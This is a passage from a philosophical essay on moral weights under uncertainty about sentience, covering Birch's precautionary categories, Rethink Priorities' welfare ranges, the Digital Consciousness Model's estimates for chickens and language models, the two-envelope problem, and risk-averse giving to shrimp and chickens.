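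Much then depends on who decides what is proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect citizens' panels to protect established human interests, which would undermine the precautions that Birch's principles seem to support. They also worry that experts would control the panels by choosing the options. Birch's remedy is to publish the list of options in advance and let outside groups add feasible proposals. Panels may also appoint extra members to speak for animals, but they don't have to. In *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* (2026), Adenitire is concerned that the principles themselves may set only a minimal standard of protection, because Birch looks for common ground between very different ethical views, including some that deny animals any moral status.

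These critics have found a weakness, but using weights would not remove it. An analyst who gives crabs a weight of 0.1 has also chosen whose values to use, and a government could ignore her figure as easily as it could ignore a panel.

### Where the strength of the evidence comes back in

Birch applies the same label to every candidate, whether the evidence that it is sentient is strong or weak. In *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, Shriver (2020) describes a choice in which the strength of the evidence matters. A fire has broken out at a research facility, and the crew can save only one group of animals. Without the fire, all of the animals would have lived for two more months in similar comfort. Shriver multiplies the number of animals in each group by an assumed probability that such animals are sentient.

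| Group | Number of animals | Probability of sentience | Expected number of sentient animals saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| Chickens | 15 | 0.80 | 12 |
| Fish | 50 | 0.60 | 30 |
| Ants | 70 | 0.10 | 7 |

On these figures, the crew should save the fish. But if every species that passed a low threshold of evidence counted equally, the crew should save the ants, because there are more of them. Shriver's other example is a choice between 99 cows that meet all ten of our criteria for sentience and 100 chickens that meet only one. A rule that ignored the difference in evidence would favor the chickens.

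Shriver concludes that precautionary rules suit basic legal protections, especially when protecting an animal that turns out not to be sentient would do little harm. For these protections he adopts a rule from Birch's *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (2017). The rule protects a whole order of animals, such as the decapods, if sound experiments find at least one credible sign of sentience in at least one of its species. When a choice requires carefully balancing harms and benefits, Shriver thinks we should usually also consider probabilities, the numbers of animals and the size of the effects.

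It is consistent to use thresholds for basic protections and weights for trade-offs. A city can require smoke alarms in every home and still send its only fire engine to the building with the most people inside. But it can be hard to tell which kind of choice we face. A rule against boiling lobsters alive looks like a basic protection, but it becomes a trade-off if the equipment needed to comply would bankrupt small restaurants. In trade-offs, Shriver needs the probabilities that Birch hoped to do without, although he admits that nobody can assign them precisely.

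Carranza Pinedo (2026) discusses how precaution should relate to uncertainty in *How precaution should track uncertainty in animal sentience judgements*. One complication is that uncertainty can come from a lack of research or from conflicting evidence. Suppose an analyst assigns a 0.2 probability of sentience to both a crab studied in hundreds of experiments and a worm that hardly anyone has studied. If sentience would make them matter equally, they have the same expected weight, but Birch's categories can separate them. The crab may be a candidate, while the worm is an investigation priority. The crab might then need protection now, whereas the worm needs research first.

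Mikeda's framework for AI systems combines thresholds with gradation. Thresholds determine when an organization has to act, and within each level the strength of the evidence determines how much weight to give the system's welfare. She sets three thresholds for each of five features: consciousness, good or bad feelings, awareness of one's own thinking, a sense of oneself over time, and agency. At the first threshold for feelings, for example, developers should avoid triggering negative signals without a reason. At the second they should monitor the system's welfare, and at the third they need a strong justification for any use that harms it.

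Her example of a system near the bottom is Replika, a companion chatbot. It remembers earlier conversations, so it reaches the first threshold for a sense of itself over time, but she finds only weak evidence that it is conscious and no credible evidence that it has feelings. Under her framework, the developer should document its design decisions and be honest with users about the chatbot's emotional responses. The duty of honesty mainly protects users, so it would make sense even if Replika had no moral status.

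Mikeda offers two ways to combine the five features into an overall stage. One treats consciousness as the foundation, so a system without evidence of it cannot reach even the first stage. The other counts how many features pass each threshold. Under this second method, a system with very strong evidence of agency and no evidence of consciousness would go straight to the highest stage. Thresholds therefore don't remove the problem of combining different kinds of evidence, and she leaves the formula for weighting that evidence to future work.

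### Choices that need only a ranking

Some choices need neither a weight nor a threshold. For example, *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* argues for rescuing a post-human instead of a human because saving the human is the only choice that could turn out to be wrong. This argument requires us to be sure that the post-human's status isn't lower than the human's. It doesn't matter whether our credence that its status is higher is 0.9 or 0.01, or whether a higher status would make it count slightly more than a human or a thousand times more.

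The argument assumes that we may save either one if they are equals. Some people think equals deserve an equal chance of rescue, so we should toss a coin. On that view, if we always saved the post-human and it turned out to be the human's equal, we would have wronged her by denying her a chance. Each option could then be wrong, and a ranking would no longer be enough to decide whom to save.

Rankings are often easier to defend than weights. Birch found it easier to compare the evidence for different animals than to say how strong it was in absolute terms. His team could say that the evidence was stronger for octopuses than for nautiluses without assigning a probability to either. If everything else is equal, that ranking is enough to decide which of the two to help.

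But other things are rarely equal. Suppose we can save either one post-human or two humans. If they all have the same status, saving the two humans seems better, but if the post-human's status is high enough, saving it is better. So we need to know how likely the post-human is to have a higher status, and how much higher. With a credence of 0.9 that the post-human is our equal and 0.1 that it has a specific higher status, a risk-neutral rescuer would save it only if that status were more than 11 times a human's.

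## What published moral weights measure, and in what unit

Most trade-offs between different kinds of beings need numbers, and some researchers have tried to supply them. The Moral Weight Project at Rethink Priorities compared 11 farmed species with humans and released its figures in January 2023. The work later became a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*. Its editor, the philosopher Bob Fischer, describes the results as "tentative, proof-of-concept."

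*New Open Access Book*, Fischer's announcement of the volume, defines a moral weight roughly as the adjustment that makes the estimated impact of helping animals comparable to that of helping humans. The project's figures estimate how well or badly an animal's life can go relative to a human's. They are moral weights in Fischer's sense only under some controversial assumptions.

### From traits to a welfare range

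There is no agreed way to measure the intensity of a feeling, so the project looked for indirect signs. It started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for. Pleasure and pain may represent things as good or bad in a way that motivates an animal, let it compare options on a common scale, or help it learn. On all these theories, the intensity of an animal's feelings could be linked to how complex its decisions are and how rich its emotions are.

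Rethink Priorities then searched the scientific literature for over 90 traits that might reveal such differences. The traits include parental care, a self-concept and reversal learning, which is the ability to switch to a new response when the old one no longer earns a reward. For each species and trait, reviewers chose "likely yes," "lean yes," "lean no," "likely no" or "unknown."

In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Duffy explains how these judgments became numbers. "Lean yes," for instance, meant a probability between 0.5 and 0.75 that the animal had the trait. Each of 10,000 simulations picked a probability from that range and used it to decide at random whether the animal had the trait. It then added up the animal's traits, counting those the researchers were most confident about five times as heavily as the rest.

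Suppose the list had only ten traits, two of them high-confidence. The project assumes that humans have every trait, so a human would score 2 × 5 + 8, or 18. An animal with one high-confidence trait and four others would score 9, and its welfare range would be 9 ÷ 18, or 0.5. The project used eight models, which differ in the traits they include and the formula they use to turn scores into ranges. One formula cubes both scores before dividing them, which would give this animal a welfare range of 0.125. Duffy gave each of the eight models, and a ninth that compares only numbers of neurons, the same chance of being correct.

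The researchers then made two adjustments. The first was for the possibility that some animals have more moments of experience per second than humans do. One possible sign of this is how fast a light can flicker before it looks steady to them. The researchers put the chance that this matters for welfare at 28%. If an animal's flicker rate is twice a human's, averaging over the two possibilities raises its welfare range by 28%. The second adjustment was to multiply each range by the probability that the animal is sentient. The table gives Rethink Priorities' results for three species, with the median probability of sentience from Duffy's calculations.

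| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Median probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.973 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.904 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.311 |

The upper figure for pigs, which is higher than the human figure of 1, comes from a model on which animals with simpler minds feel things more intensely because they can't reason their feelings away. For example, a dog whose owner is packing for a trip can't tell itself that the owner will be back on Sunday. A rival model, on which sophisticated minds can enjoy higher pleasures, gives pigs between 0.23 and 0.49.

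For shrimp, the choice between a median and a mean matters as much as the choice between models. Duffy's version of the results has a median of 0.029 but a mean of 0.19, more than six times as high, because a few simulations produced very large ranges. An expected weight is a mean, so a risk-neutral donor who multiplies the published median by a number of shrimp does not get the expected value. The project's researchers preferred medians because means tend to be skewed, and have discouraged relying on the figures where much precision is needed.

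### Which parts are evidence

| Step | What comes from evidence | What the researchers stipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the traits | Published studies of each species | A trait with no evidence either way counts as absent |
| Adding up the scores | Nothing | High-confidence traits count five times as much, and humans have every trait |
| Turning scores into ranges | Neuron counts, in one of the nine models | All nine models are equally likely to be correct |
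| Adjusting for the speed of experience | Measurements of flicker perception | The 28% chance that these matter |
| Adjusting for sentience | Studies of behavior | Three researchers' earlier estimates, and how far new evidence should move them |

The last of these stipulations shows how much freedom the researchers had. Some behaviors that suggest sentience also occur unconsciously in humans, so Duffy compared each animal's score for such behaviors with the score for unconscious human processes. She then raised the ratio to the power of ¼ to make the update more cautious, which would turn a ratio of 16 into 2. A power of ½, which she thinks would have been equally justified, would have turned it into 4. No study of shrimp was available for this step, so she used the earlier estimates for crabs.

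Counting unknown traits as absent also lowers the scores of animals that scientists have studied little. Rethink Priorities suspects that this largely explains why carp and salmon score lower than pigs and chickens. Bees have a higher median than salmon (0.071 versus 0.056), which the researchers find implausible. They kept the result because they had no principled way to correct it.

The intervals in the first table are wide, but they still leave out much of the uncertainty because, as Duffy points out, they hold only if the method is sound. Someone who doubts that reversal learning is related to the intensity of pain should have a wider interval than the published one, and perhaps a different median.

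Rethink Priorities reports medians to three decimal places, but it calls these estimates placeholders and is more confident in some broader claims. For example, it has a credence of 0.65 that, if hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, humans and the farmed vertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of one another. If true, this would rule out the view that a sentient pig has a thousandth of a human's capacity for pain.

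### The ethics behind the figures

Rethink Priorities assumes hedonism, the theory that welfare consists only of good and bad experiences. It argues that rejecting hedonism might reduce the animals' figures by about two-thirds but not by much more, since pleasure and pain are important on most other theories too. It also assumes the unitarian view that every being has the same moral status, so the chicken's figure isn't lowered for lesser status. Of the four quantities that a fraction can express, 0.332 combines a welfare range with a credence in sentience and leaves out degrees of status.

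A chicken's welfare range concerns a single moment, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one human. Comparing whole lives also requires lifespans. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80.

To compare charities, the project converts welfare into disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a standard measure of lost health. Averting one DALY is worth the difference in welfare between a year at the best human level and a year at the neutral point. The best level here means the average welfare of an average person in full health, not the greatest pleasure anyone could feel. If human welfare ranges from −50 to 50, with neutral at 0, averting one DALY is worth 50.

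In Rethink Priorities' illustration, a chicken's welfare can range from −5 to 5, and moving a hen from conventional cages to a cage-free barn raises her welfare from −2.5 to −1.25. The gain is 1.25 ÷ 50, or 0.025 DALYs per hen per year. With the published median of 0.332, the gain would be 0.083 DALYs, so moving 12 hens for a year would do about as much good as saving one healthy year of human life.

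This conversion assumes that a hen's worst state is as bad as her best state is good. If her welfare ranged from −9 to 1, the range would be the same size, but the same proportional improvement would be worth 2.25 ÷ 50, or 0.045 DALYs. Two analysts could therefore agree on a hen's welfare range and still disagree by almost a factor of two about how many DALYs the barn is worth.

### A model of the credence alone

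A later paper, *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), estimates just one of these factors, the probability that a system is conscious. "Conscious" here means having experiences of any kind. Because experts disagree about what consciousness requires, the model includes 13 "stances." Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, on which consciousness involves making selected information widely available within a system. Others are more informal, such as the idea that similarity to living organisms is the best guide to whether a system is conscious.

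The evidence consists of 206 indicators, such as whether a system is carbon-based, represents itself, or can solve unfamiliar visual puzzles. These are evidence for 20 broader features, such as attention and intelligence, which each stance treats as stronger or weaker evidence of consciousness. Shiller and colleagues asked experts how likely large language models and chickens were to have each indicator, and supplied their own answers for humans and for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They averaged the stances' results, giving more weight to stances that 13 consciousness experts found more plausible.

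| System | Probability of consciousness | Lowest and highest medians among the stances |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.6 to 0.96 |
| Chickens | 0.49 | 0.2 to 0.82 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.57 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | At most 0.03 |

Shiller and colleagues gave every system the same prior probability of one in six, partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. They warn against concluding that the language models had an 8% chance of being conscious, and put more trust in the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favors consciousness whatever the prior. For the language models, the ratio is 0.43. A prior of one in six means odds of 1 to 5, or 0.2. Multiplying by 0.43 gives odds of 0.086, which is a probability of 0.08. With a prior of one in two, the same evidence would give a probability of 0.30.

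The estimated probability that chickens are sentient depends heavily on the prior. The welfare range project's median estimate is 0.904, almost twice the newer model's 0.49, because it started from a higher prior. The evidence favors chickens more in the newer model, where the likelihood ratio is 4.6. In the older project, the evidence moved the median from 0.822 to 0.904, which only about doubles the odds. Replacing 0.904 with 0.49 and changing nothing else would lower the chicken's welfare range from 0.332 to about 0.18.

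The model doesn't estimate how much a conscious system would matter. A system might have experiences without any of them feeling good or bad, and the model doesn't measure how intense its feelings would be or what moral status it would have. An analyst who wants an expected weight has to get those factors from other sources.

The model treats consciousness as either present or absent, so its output is a credence that a system is conscious. But Shiller and colleagues suggest that someone who thinks consciousness is vague or comes in degrees might instead read the output as how determinately conscious the system is, or as the expected amount of its consciousness. The same 0.08 could then represent either a small chance of full consciousness or a faint degree of it.

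### Status-adjusted welfare

Neither project measures moral status, but someone who believes in degrees of it can add it as a further factor. Schukraft, in *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, an earlier study for Rethink Priorities, gives a formula for this:

status-adjusted welfare = amount of welfare × moral status

Schukraft's formula multiplies a being's welfare by its moral status, a number from 0 to 1. If a dog with a status of 0.5 gains 6 units of welfare, its status-adjusted gain is 3. A unitarian gives every being with moral standing a status of 1, so the adjusted gain equals the welfare gain. Schukraft hopes that unitarians and those who think status comes in degrees can therefore both use the formula to state their disagreement.

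The formula makes it easy to count a being's capacity for welfare twice, which is Delon's objection to Kagan's theory, because Kagan and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne both connect moral status to that capacity. Schukraft doubts that lives should gain extra value through higher status merely because they were more valuable to begin with. He prefers to say that some of the same psychological features determine both capacity for welfare and moral status, without one determining the other.

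That avoids the circularity but doesn't fully answer the charge. Suppose a dog's simpler emotions make its worst suffering half as bad as a human's, and also give it half a human's status. Its worst suffering then counts a quarter as much as a human's. Multiplying the two discounts is fine if each has its own reason. But the defender of hierarchy has to say what the second reason is, and she can't cite the fact that simpler emotions produce less suffering, because she has already used it to justify the first discount.

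The risk of double counting is greater with published figures, because they don't show which traits went into them. In the welfare range project, a self-concept counts as a sign of more intense feelings, and many philosophers also think self-awareness raises moral status. Someone who multiplies the project's figure for chickens, 0.332, by a low moral status because chickens lack self-awareness may be discounting them twice for the same missing trait.

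Writers also disagree about which term is neutral. Schukraft avoided "moral weight" because he thought it favored the hierarchical view, and noted that one could informally describe unitarians as people who reject moral weights. A reader on the forum where he published the study thought instead that "status-adjusted welfare" suggested that status needs adjusting for, whereas "moral weight" left the question open. The reader also pointed out that the terms aren't synonyms, because a weight is something we multiply welfare by and status-adjusted welfare is the result.

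They also disagreed about what Muehlhauser meant by "moral weight." The reader thought he probably meant moral status, and Schukraft thought he meant capacity for welfare. The reader granted that Schukraft was probably right but quoted a sentence of Muehlhauser's that sounded more like moral status, and Schukraft conceded that the text was unclear. There is also a mathematical reason why they might not have been able to tell from his recommendations which factor he was grading.

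### Why choices cannot separate the two factors

Suppose that an analyst ranks options by total status-adjusted welfare. Let *sᵢ* be the moral status of being *i*, and let *uᵢ(a)* be the welfare it gains under option *a*. The value of the option is

V(a) = s₁u₁(a) + s₂u₂(a) + … + sₙuₙ(a).

Now pick one being, *k*, and any positive number *c*. Multiply the being's status by *c* and divide its welfare gain under every option by *c*. Its contribution to the total becomes

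(c × sₖ) × (uₖ(a) ÷ c) = sₖuₖ(a),

which is what it was before. The other contributions haven't changed, so every option has the same total and the ranking stays the same. Doubling a being's status while halving all the figures for its welfare is the case where *c* is 2. Multiplying each being's contribution by a credence in its sentience would make no difference to the proof.

For example, Kim and Lee can each help either a hen or a human, and both think the human would be spared 3 units of suffering. Kim thinks the hen would be spared 4 units, but she gives hens a status of 0.5, so she counts the hen's relief as 2 and helps the human. Lee gives hens full status but thinks the hen would be spared only 2 units, so he helps the human too. If Lee's estimates for hens are always half of Kim's, they will always make the same choice, and we couldn't tell from their donations that only Kim gives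 hens a lower status than humans.

The proof assumes that each being's contribution is proportional to its welfare. Suppose instead that the analyst gives priority to the worse off by taking the square root of each being's welfare level before multiplying by status. A hen with full status, counted as 1, and a welfare level of 16 contributes √16, or 4. If we quadruple her status and divide her welfare by four, she contributes 4 × √4, or 8. We could therefore tell from the analyst's choices whether the analyst was grading status or welfare, but only if we already knew about the square roots.

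A unitarian can reply more generally that choices are not the only evidence. A $6 grocery bill doesn't show whether someone bought two pounds of apples at $3 a pound or three pounds at $2, but weighing the apples would. Researchers can likewise study how intense an animal's feelings are without asking how much those feelings matter. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* describes starting from a theory of welfare and finding measurable stand-ins for it. If such research showed that hens feel half as much pain as Kim supposed, she would have to lower her welfare figures, and could keep making the same choices only by raising her estimate of the hens' moral status.

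The reply is right in principle, but the scale is not yet very good. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2022) concludes that every available method is imperfect, though a better understanding of the biology of sentience should help. Rethink Priorities admits that it cannot independently check whether its welfare ranges are accurate. In the ten-trait example, the same evidence gave a welfare range of 0.5 under one formula and 0.125 under another, so Kim has plenty of room to adjust her figures.

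Better measurements would also determine only one of the two factors. As with the crab's pain, they cannot show whether equal pains count equally, so someone who assigns hens a status below 1 needs a moral argument for it, such as Kagan's.

### Two envelopes

Moral weights can be hard to average as well as to divide into factors. Even if we know how likely a chicken is to count for each possible fraction of a human, there may be more than one way to average those fractions.

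The problem gets its name from a puzzle about money. You hold an envelope and know that a second one contains either twice as much or half as much, and you think the two are equally likely. If yours contains $100, the other contains $200 or $50, an average of $125, so you should apparently switch. But you could reason the same way if you held the other envelope.

Suppose a chicken is equally likely to count for 1% as much as a human or for just as much as a human. We can express this by fixing either the human's value or the chicken's at 1.

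| Value fixed at 1 | If a chicken counts for 1% | If they count the same | Expected value of the human | Expected value of the chicken | Chicken relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's | Human 1, chicken 0.01 | Both 1 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Chicken's | Human 100, chicken 1 | Both 1 | 50.5 | 1 | About 0.02 |

Both rows use the same probabilities, but if a charity can help either ten chickens or one human, the first row favors the chickens by 5.05 to 1 and the second favors the human by 50.5 to 10.

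Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, discussed an example in which we can help either two elephants or one human. In the example, an elephant is equally likely to count for a quarter as much as a human or for the same amount. In human units, the two elephants are worth 0.5 or 2, an average of 1.25, which is more than the one human, so we should help the elephants. In elephant units, the human is worth 4 or 1, an average of 2.5, which is more than the two elephants, so we should help the human.

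Holden Karnofsky raised the problem in 2018 while considering how a grantmaker should divide money between helping humans and helping animals. In his version, a chicken is equally likely to count for 1% of a human or for almost nothing. If we set the human's value at 1, the chicken's expected value is 0.005. If we instead set the chicken's value at 1, the human is worth either 100 or some astronomical number, so the human's expected value is astronomical. If the chicken might count for exactly nothing, the second calculation requires dividing by zero.

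The two methods disagree because a ratio doesn't say how much anything matters. Let a human's value be *a* if the chicken counts for 1% and *b* if they count the same. The chicken's expected value divided by the human's is then

(0.01a + b) ÷ (a + b).

If we fix the human's value, *a* and *b* are equal and the result is 0.505. If we fix the chicken's value, *a* is a hundred times *b* and the result is about 0.02. Other choices of *a* and *b* can give any figure between 0.01 and 1. The even odds therefore don't determine the answer unless we also specify how much a human matters in one case compared with the other.

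One proposal for moral weights is to hold the human's value fixed. We know how bad human suffering is from experiencing it, and learning more about its causes doesn't change that. A toothache matters just as much if the human brain turns out to have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion. We understand a chicken's pain only by comparison with our own, so we are unsure how much the chicken's pain matters, not how much ours does.

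This works well for uncertainty about the facts of consciousness, but it has the odd consequence that two impartial groups who agree about the odds can each put the other first. For example, humans and aliens might know their own suffering equally well, and both might think there is a 50% chance that alien suffering is twice as bad as human suffering and a 50% chance that it is half as bad. If humans fix their own value at 1, they give the aliens an expected weight of 1.25. If the aliens fix their own value at 1, they give humans the same weight. A defender can reply that the two groups don't have quite the same evidence, since each knows only its own suffering directly.

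The solution also leaves open which human experience to use as the fixed unit. Suppose someone thinks an unpleasant feeling is equally likely to matter twice as much as a frustrated preference or half as much. Both are human experiences, and whichever one is fixed, the expected importance of the other is 1.25 times as great.

Rethink Priorities in effect uses the human as its unit, because it divides each animal's score by a human's before combining its models. If two models gave an animal 0.5 and 0.125, the animal would be worth 0.3125 of a human on average. If the models were averaged in the animal's units instead, a human would be worth 5 animals (the mean of 2 and 8), so the animal would be worth 0.2 of a human.

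The published medians give the same comparison between species whichever one we fix as the unit. Inverting every ratio reverses their order but leaves the same one in the middle, so if the median chicken-to-human ratio is 0.332, the median human-to-chicken ratio is 1 ÷ 0.332. But a donor who needs an expected value has to use a mean, and means can give different comparisons depending on which species is fixed.

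### Sharing resources instead of averaging

Some of the uncertainty behind a moral weight is about moral theories, and fixing the human's value is harder to justify in that case. Even when two theories both assign numbers to options, those numbers don't determine how the theories' units compare. Makins (2025) calls this the scale problem in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*.

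In his example, a lottery winner is choosing between giving the money to a malaria charity and giving it to her family. She has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that values these options at 1,000 and 10, and 0.6 in a theory that values them at 40 and 60. The charity's expected value is 424 and the family's is 40. But the second theory's values could just as well be 4,000 and 6,000, since its ranking and proportions would stay the same. The charity's expected value would then be 2,800 and the family's 3,604.

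Makins suggests asking how much the chooser would want each option if a given theory were true, which puts every theory on the same scale, the strength of her own desires. Using this method for chickens would give a usable weight, but that weight would partly reflect how much she cares about morality compared with her other goals.

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd avoids a common scale. He imagines a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favors global health charities and 40% in one that favors protecting future generations from climate change. If, under each theory, the charity it favors does five times as much good per dollar as the other, and we treat the theories' units as equal, then maximizing expected value sends every dollar to global health. Lloyd thinks it is more appropriate to split the money 60 to 40.

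To get this result, he treats each theory as an agent who owns a share of the donor's resources in proportion to her credence in that theory. The agents may spend their shares as they like or trade them. Suppose the donor is choosing a career and where to donate. Under one theory, it matters most that she works on climate research, and under the other, that she donates to global health. The climate agent could use its share of her money to buy some of the other agent's share of her working hours. Each agent would then get more of what matters under its theory, without anyone having to compare the theories' units.

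Under Lloyd's method, a donor with 70% credence that only humans count and 30% credence that chickens count equally would give 30% of her budget to chickens. She would not need to estimate what a chicken is worth, and the method would not produce an estimate. The drawback is that her split would be the same whether the money could help a thousand chickens or a billion, unless a trade between the two shares would be better according to both theories.

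Lloyd defends proportional splitting only for moral uncertainty. He regards people's tendency to divide their savings among whatever funds they are offered as a bias, not a sensible response to uncertainty about facts. The donor would therefore have to separate her doubts about whether chickens feel pain from her doubts about whether their pain counts equally. She could use expected value for the first and proportional shares for the second. A published weight that already combined the two would be of little use to her.

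### Whether choosing a unit is a moral claim

If we know how much a human and a chicken matter in each possible case, we can record both values in human units or chicken units, just as we can measure a road in miles or kilometers. This works as long as the unit stands for the same amount in every case. It is a mistake to set the human's value at 1 in every case without asking whether a human matters the same amount in each.

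When we are uncertain how much pain a chicken feels, the assumption that a human's value stays the same is mainly a factual one. It is reasonable, because discovering that chickens feel intense pain wouldn't make human pain any milder.

Uncertainty about hierarchy is different because the expected weight depends on why the hierarchical view might be true. Suppose an analyst gives equal probability to the unitarian view, on which a chicken's pain counts the same as an equal human pain, and a hierarchical view on which it counts for 1% as much. If the hierarchical view would be true because animals' interests deserve a discount, human pain matters equally on both views and the chicken's expected weight is 0.505. But the hierarchical view might instead be true because human capacities give human interests a special importance that unitarians overlook. Human pain could then matter a hundred times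 as much as unitarians think, while the chicken's pain matters as much as they think, and the chicken's expected weight would be about 0.02.

The two versions of hierarchy agree about every trade-off between humans and chickens, so someone certain of either would act the same way. They give different results only when the analyst combines them with a rival theory. By the argument of the rescaling proof, she can't tell which version she holds from her choices under the hierarchical view, or by studying chickens. Fixing the human's value commits her to the first version, a moral claim about why humans count for more, and makes the chicken's weight about 25 times as large.

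## Whether probability and degree can share one number

Two very different beings can have the same expected weight, even when measured in the same unit. Suppose A is certainly sentient and its interests certainly count a tenth as much as a human's. B has only a 10% chance of being sentient, but if it is, its interests count as much as a human's. A's expected weight is 1 × 0.1 and B's is 0.1 × 1. Both come to 0.1, so Sebo's expected value principle gives them the same priority.

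To compare them, let one unit be the value of sparing a human a day of severe pain. Every A faces a day of equally severe pain, and so does every B if Bs can feel anything.

### Twenty As and twenty Bs

Sparing 20 As achieves exactly 2 units. Sparing 20 Bs has the same expected value, but it carries a 10% chance of achieving 20 units and a 90% chance of achieving nothing, because all Bs have the same kind of nervous system and so either all of them are sentient or none is.

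If each B instead had an independent 10% chance of being sentient, the chance that none of the 20 was sentient would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Sparing them would usually achieve between 1 and 4 units. An expected weight describes one being at a time, so it leaves out whether the beings' chances of sentience are independent.

These links can extend across species. Clatterbuck imagines a donor, Shane, who won't pay to help shrimp because he thinks they have only a 0.1 chance of being sentient. But he might divide his money among shrimp, honeybees, black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms, even if he gives each the same 0.1 chance. If the five chances are independent, the chance that at least one species is sentient is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. Clatterbuck gives 0.5, which adds the five chances and so counts overlaps more than once. If instead either all five species are sentient or none is, the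 chance is still 0.1, and Shane gains nothing by dividing his money.

It is hard to know which assumption is closer to the truth. In Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare*, McAuliffe suggests that the chance that vertebrates have experiences may be fairly independent of the chance that invertebrates do, because some of the earliest vertebrates may have had experiences before any invertebrate did. Independence is harder to assume for close relatives. In a forum discussion of *The shrimp bet*, one commenter argues that if crabs and lobsters process something like pain, we should expect shrimp to do so too, unless we have strong reasons to think the ability evolved or was lost somewhere between them.

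### What a test is worth

Suppose the same money could instead spare one human, which is worth 1 unit. Without further evidence, a risk-neutral donor should spare the 20 As or the 20 Bs, since 2 is more than 1. But if she can first run a perfect test of whether Bs are sentient, she can spare them if they are and spare the human if they aren't. The expected value is then

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9.

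The test is worth 0.9 units, almost as much as sparing a human. A test of whether As are sentient would be worth nothing, because she already knows the answer.

The test's value also depends on the alternative. It would be worth 1.8 units if the money could spare two humans, because the choice would then be as close as possible. If the money could spare 25 humans, the test would be worthless, because she should help the humans whatever the result.

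Real tests are imperfect but can still be useful. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not Bs are sentient. A positive result would raise her credence from 0.1 to 0.31, and a negative result would lower it to 0.027. She would spare the Bs after a positive result and the human after a negative one, for an expected value of 2.34. A test that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because even after a negative result her credence would be 0.07 and the 20 Bs would have an expected value of 1.4, still more than the human's 1.

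The link between the Bs makes helping them riskier, but it also makes research on them more efficient. If their chances were independent, a perfect test of one B would reveal nothing about the other 19. Even if that B turned out not to be sentient, the others would have an expected value of 1.9, so the donor would still help them. Because real shrimp are probably either all sentient or all not, a study of a few could inform decisions about the hundreds of billions that farms kill each year. Clatterbuck suspects that information about the sentience of such numerous animals is very valuable.

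### What hindsight can show

Suppose a donor can spare a human one day of severe pain or spare a single A or B five days of it. At a weight of 0.1, the five days count for 0.5 units, so she helps the human. If she left an A in pain and later learned that As are sentient, she would have no reason to regret her choice, because she had already taken their sentience into account.

If she left a B in pain, she might later learn that she had let a being that counts as much as a human suffer for five days to spare someone else one day of suffering. She might not be to blame, because she acted reasonably on her evidence, but the B would have been gravely wronged in the sense that its interests got a tenth of the weight they deserved. She might owe it help or compensation. The staff who wrongly assumed that Kate Bainbridge was unconscious had a similar reason for regret, even if their assumption was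 reasonable.

The opposite mistake is also possible only with a B. If we protect AI systems that turn out not to be sentient, we may waste resources, and *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) adds that constraining AI development could deprive many others of its benefits. The expected value calculation accounts for both possible mistakes, but the final 0.1 doesn't show that either is possible. Someone who knows that both are possible has a reason to prefer choices she can reverse if the evidence changes.

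### Caution can point in opposite directions

A risk-neutral donor who can't run a test has no reason to prefer 20 As to 20 Bs. Many people would have a preference, though for different reasons. Clatterbuck distinguishes aversion to the worst outcomes, to wasted effort and to unclear probabilities. Clatterbuck and the philosopher Bob Fischer return to the problem in *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (2024).

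Clatterbuck models aversion to the worst outcomes with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) explains that we can value a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. A risk-averse chooser gives the improvements less weight than their probabilities, for instance by squaring the probabilities. A coin flip that wins $200 on heads and loses $100 on tails has an expected value of $50. A chooser who squares the probabilities starts with −$100 and adds 0.5² × $300, or $75, so she values the bet at −$25 and turns it down.

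If she does nothing for the Bs, the worst outcome is that 20 sentient beings suffer, which is worth −20. The chance of avoiding this is 0.9, but she squares it to 0.81, so doing nothing is worth −20 + 0.81 × 20, or −3.8. Helping the Bs raises this to 0, a gain of 3.8, so she acts as if their chance of being sentient were 0.19 rather than 0.1.

If she is averse to wasted effort, she applies the same squaring to the difference her action makes. By this measure, the worst result of helping the Bs is achieving nothing. She squares the 0.1 chance of achieving 20 units to get 0.01, so helping them is worth only 0.2.

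The table shows the gain over doing nothing for these choices and for three programs in Clatterbuck's report. The chicken program raises the value of each chicken's life from −1 to 1.

| Who benefits | Credence in sentience | Risk-neutral | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to wasted effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 As | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 Bs | 0.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| One human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
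| 100 million shrimp | 0.1 | 100,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million chickens | 0.9 | 1,800,000 | 1,820,000 | 1,620,000 |
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

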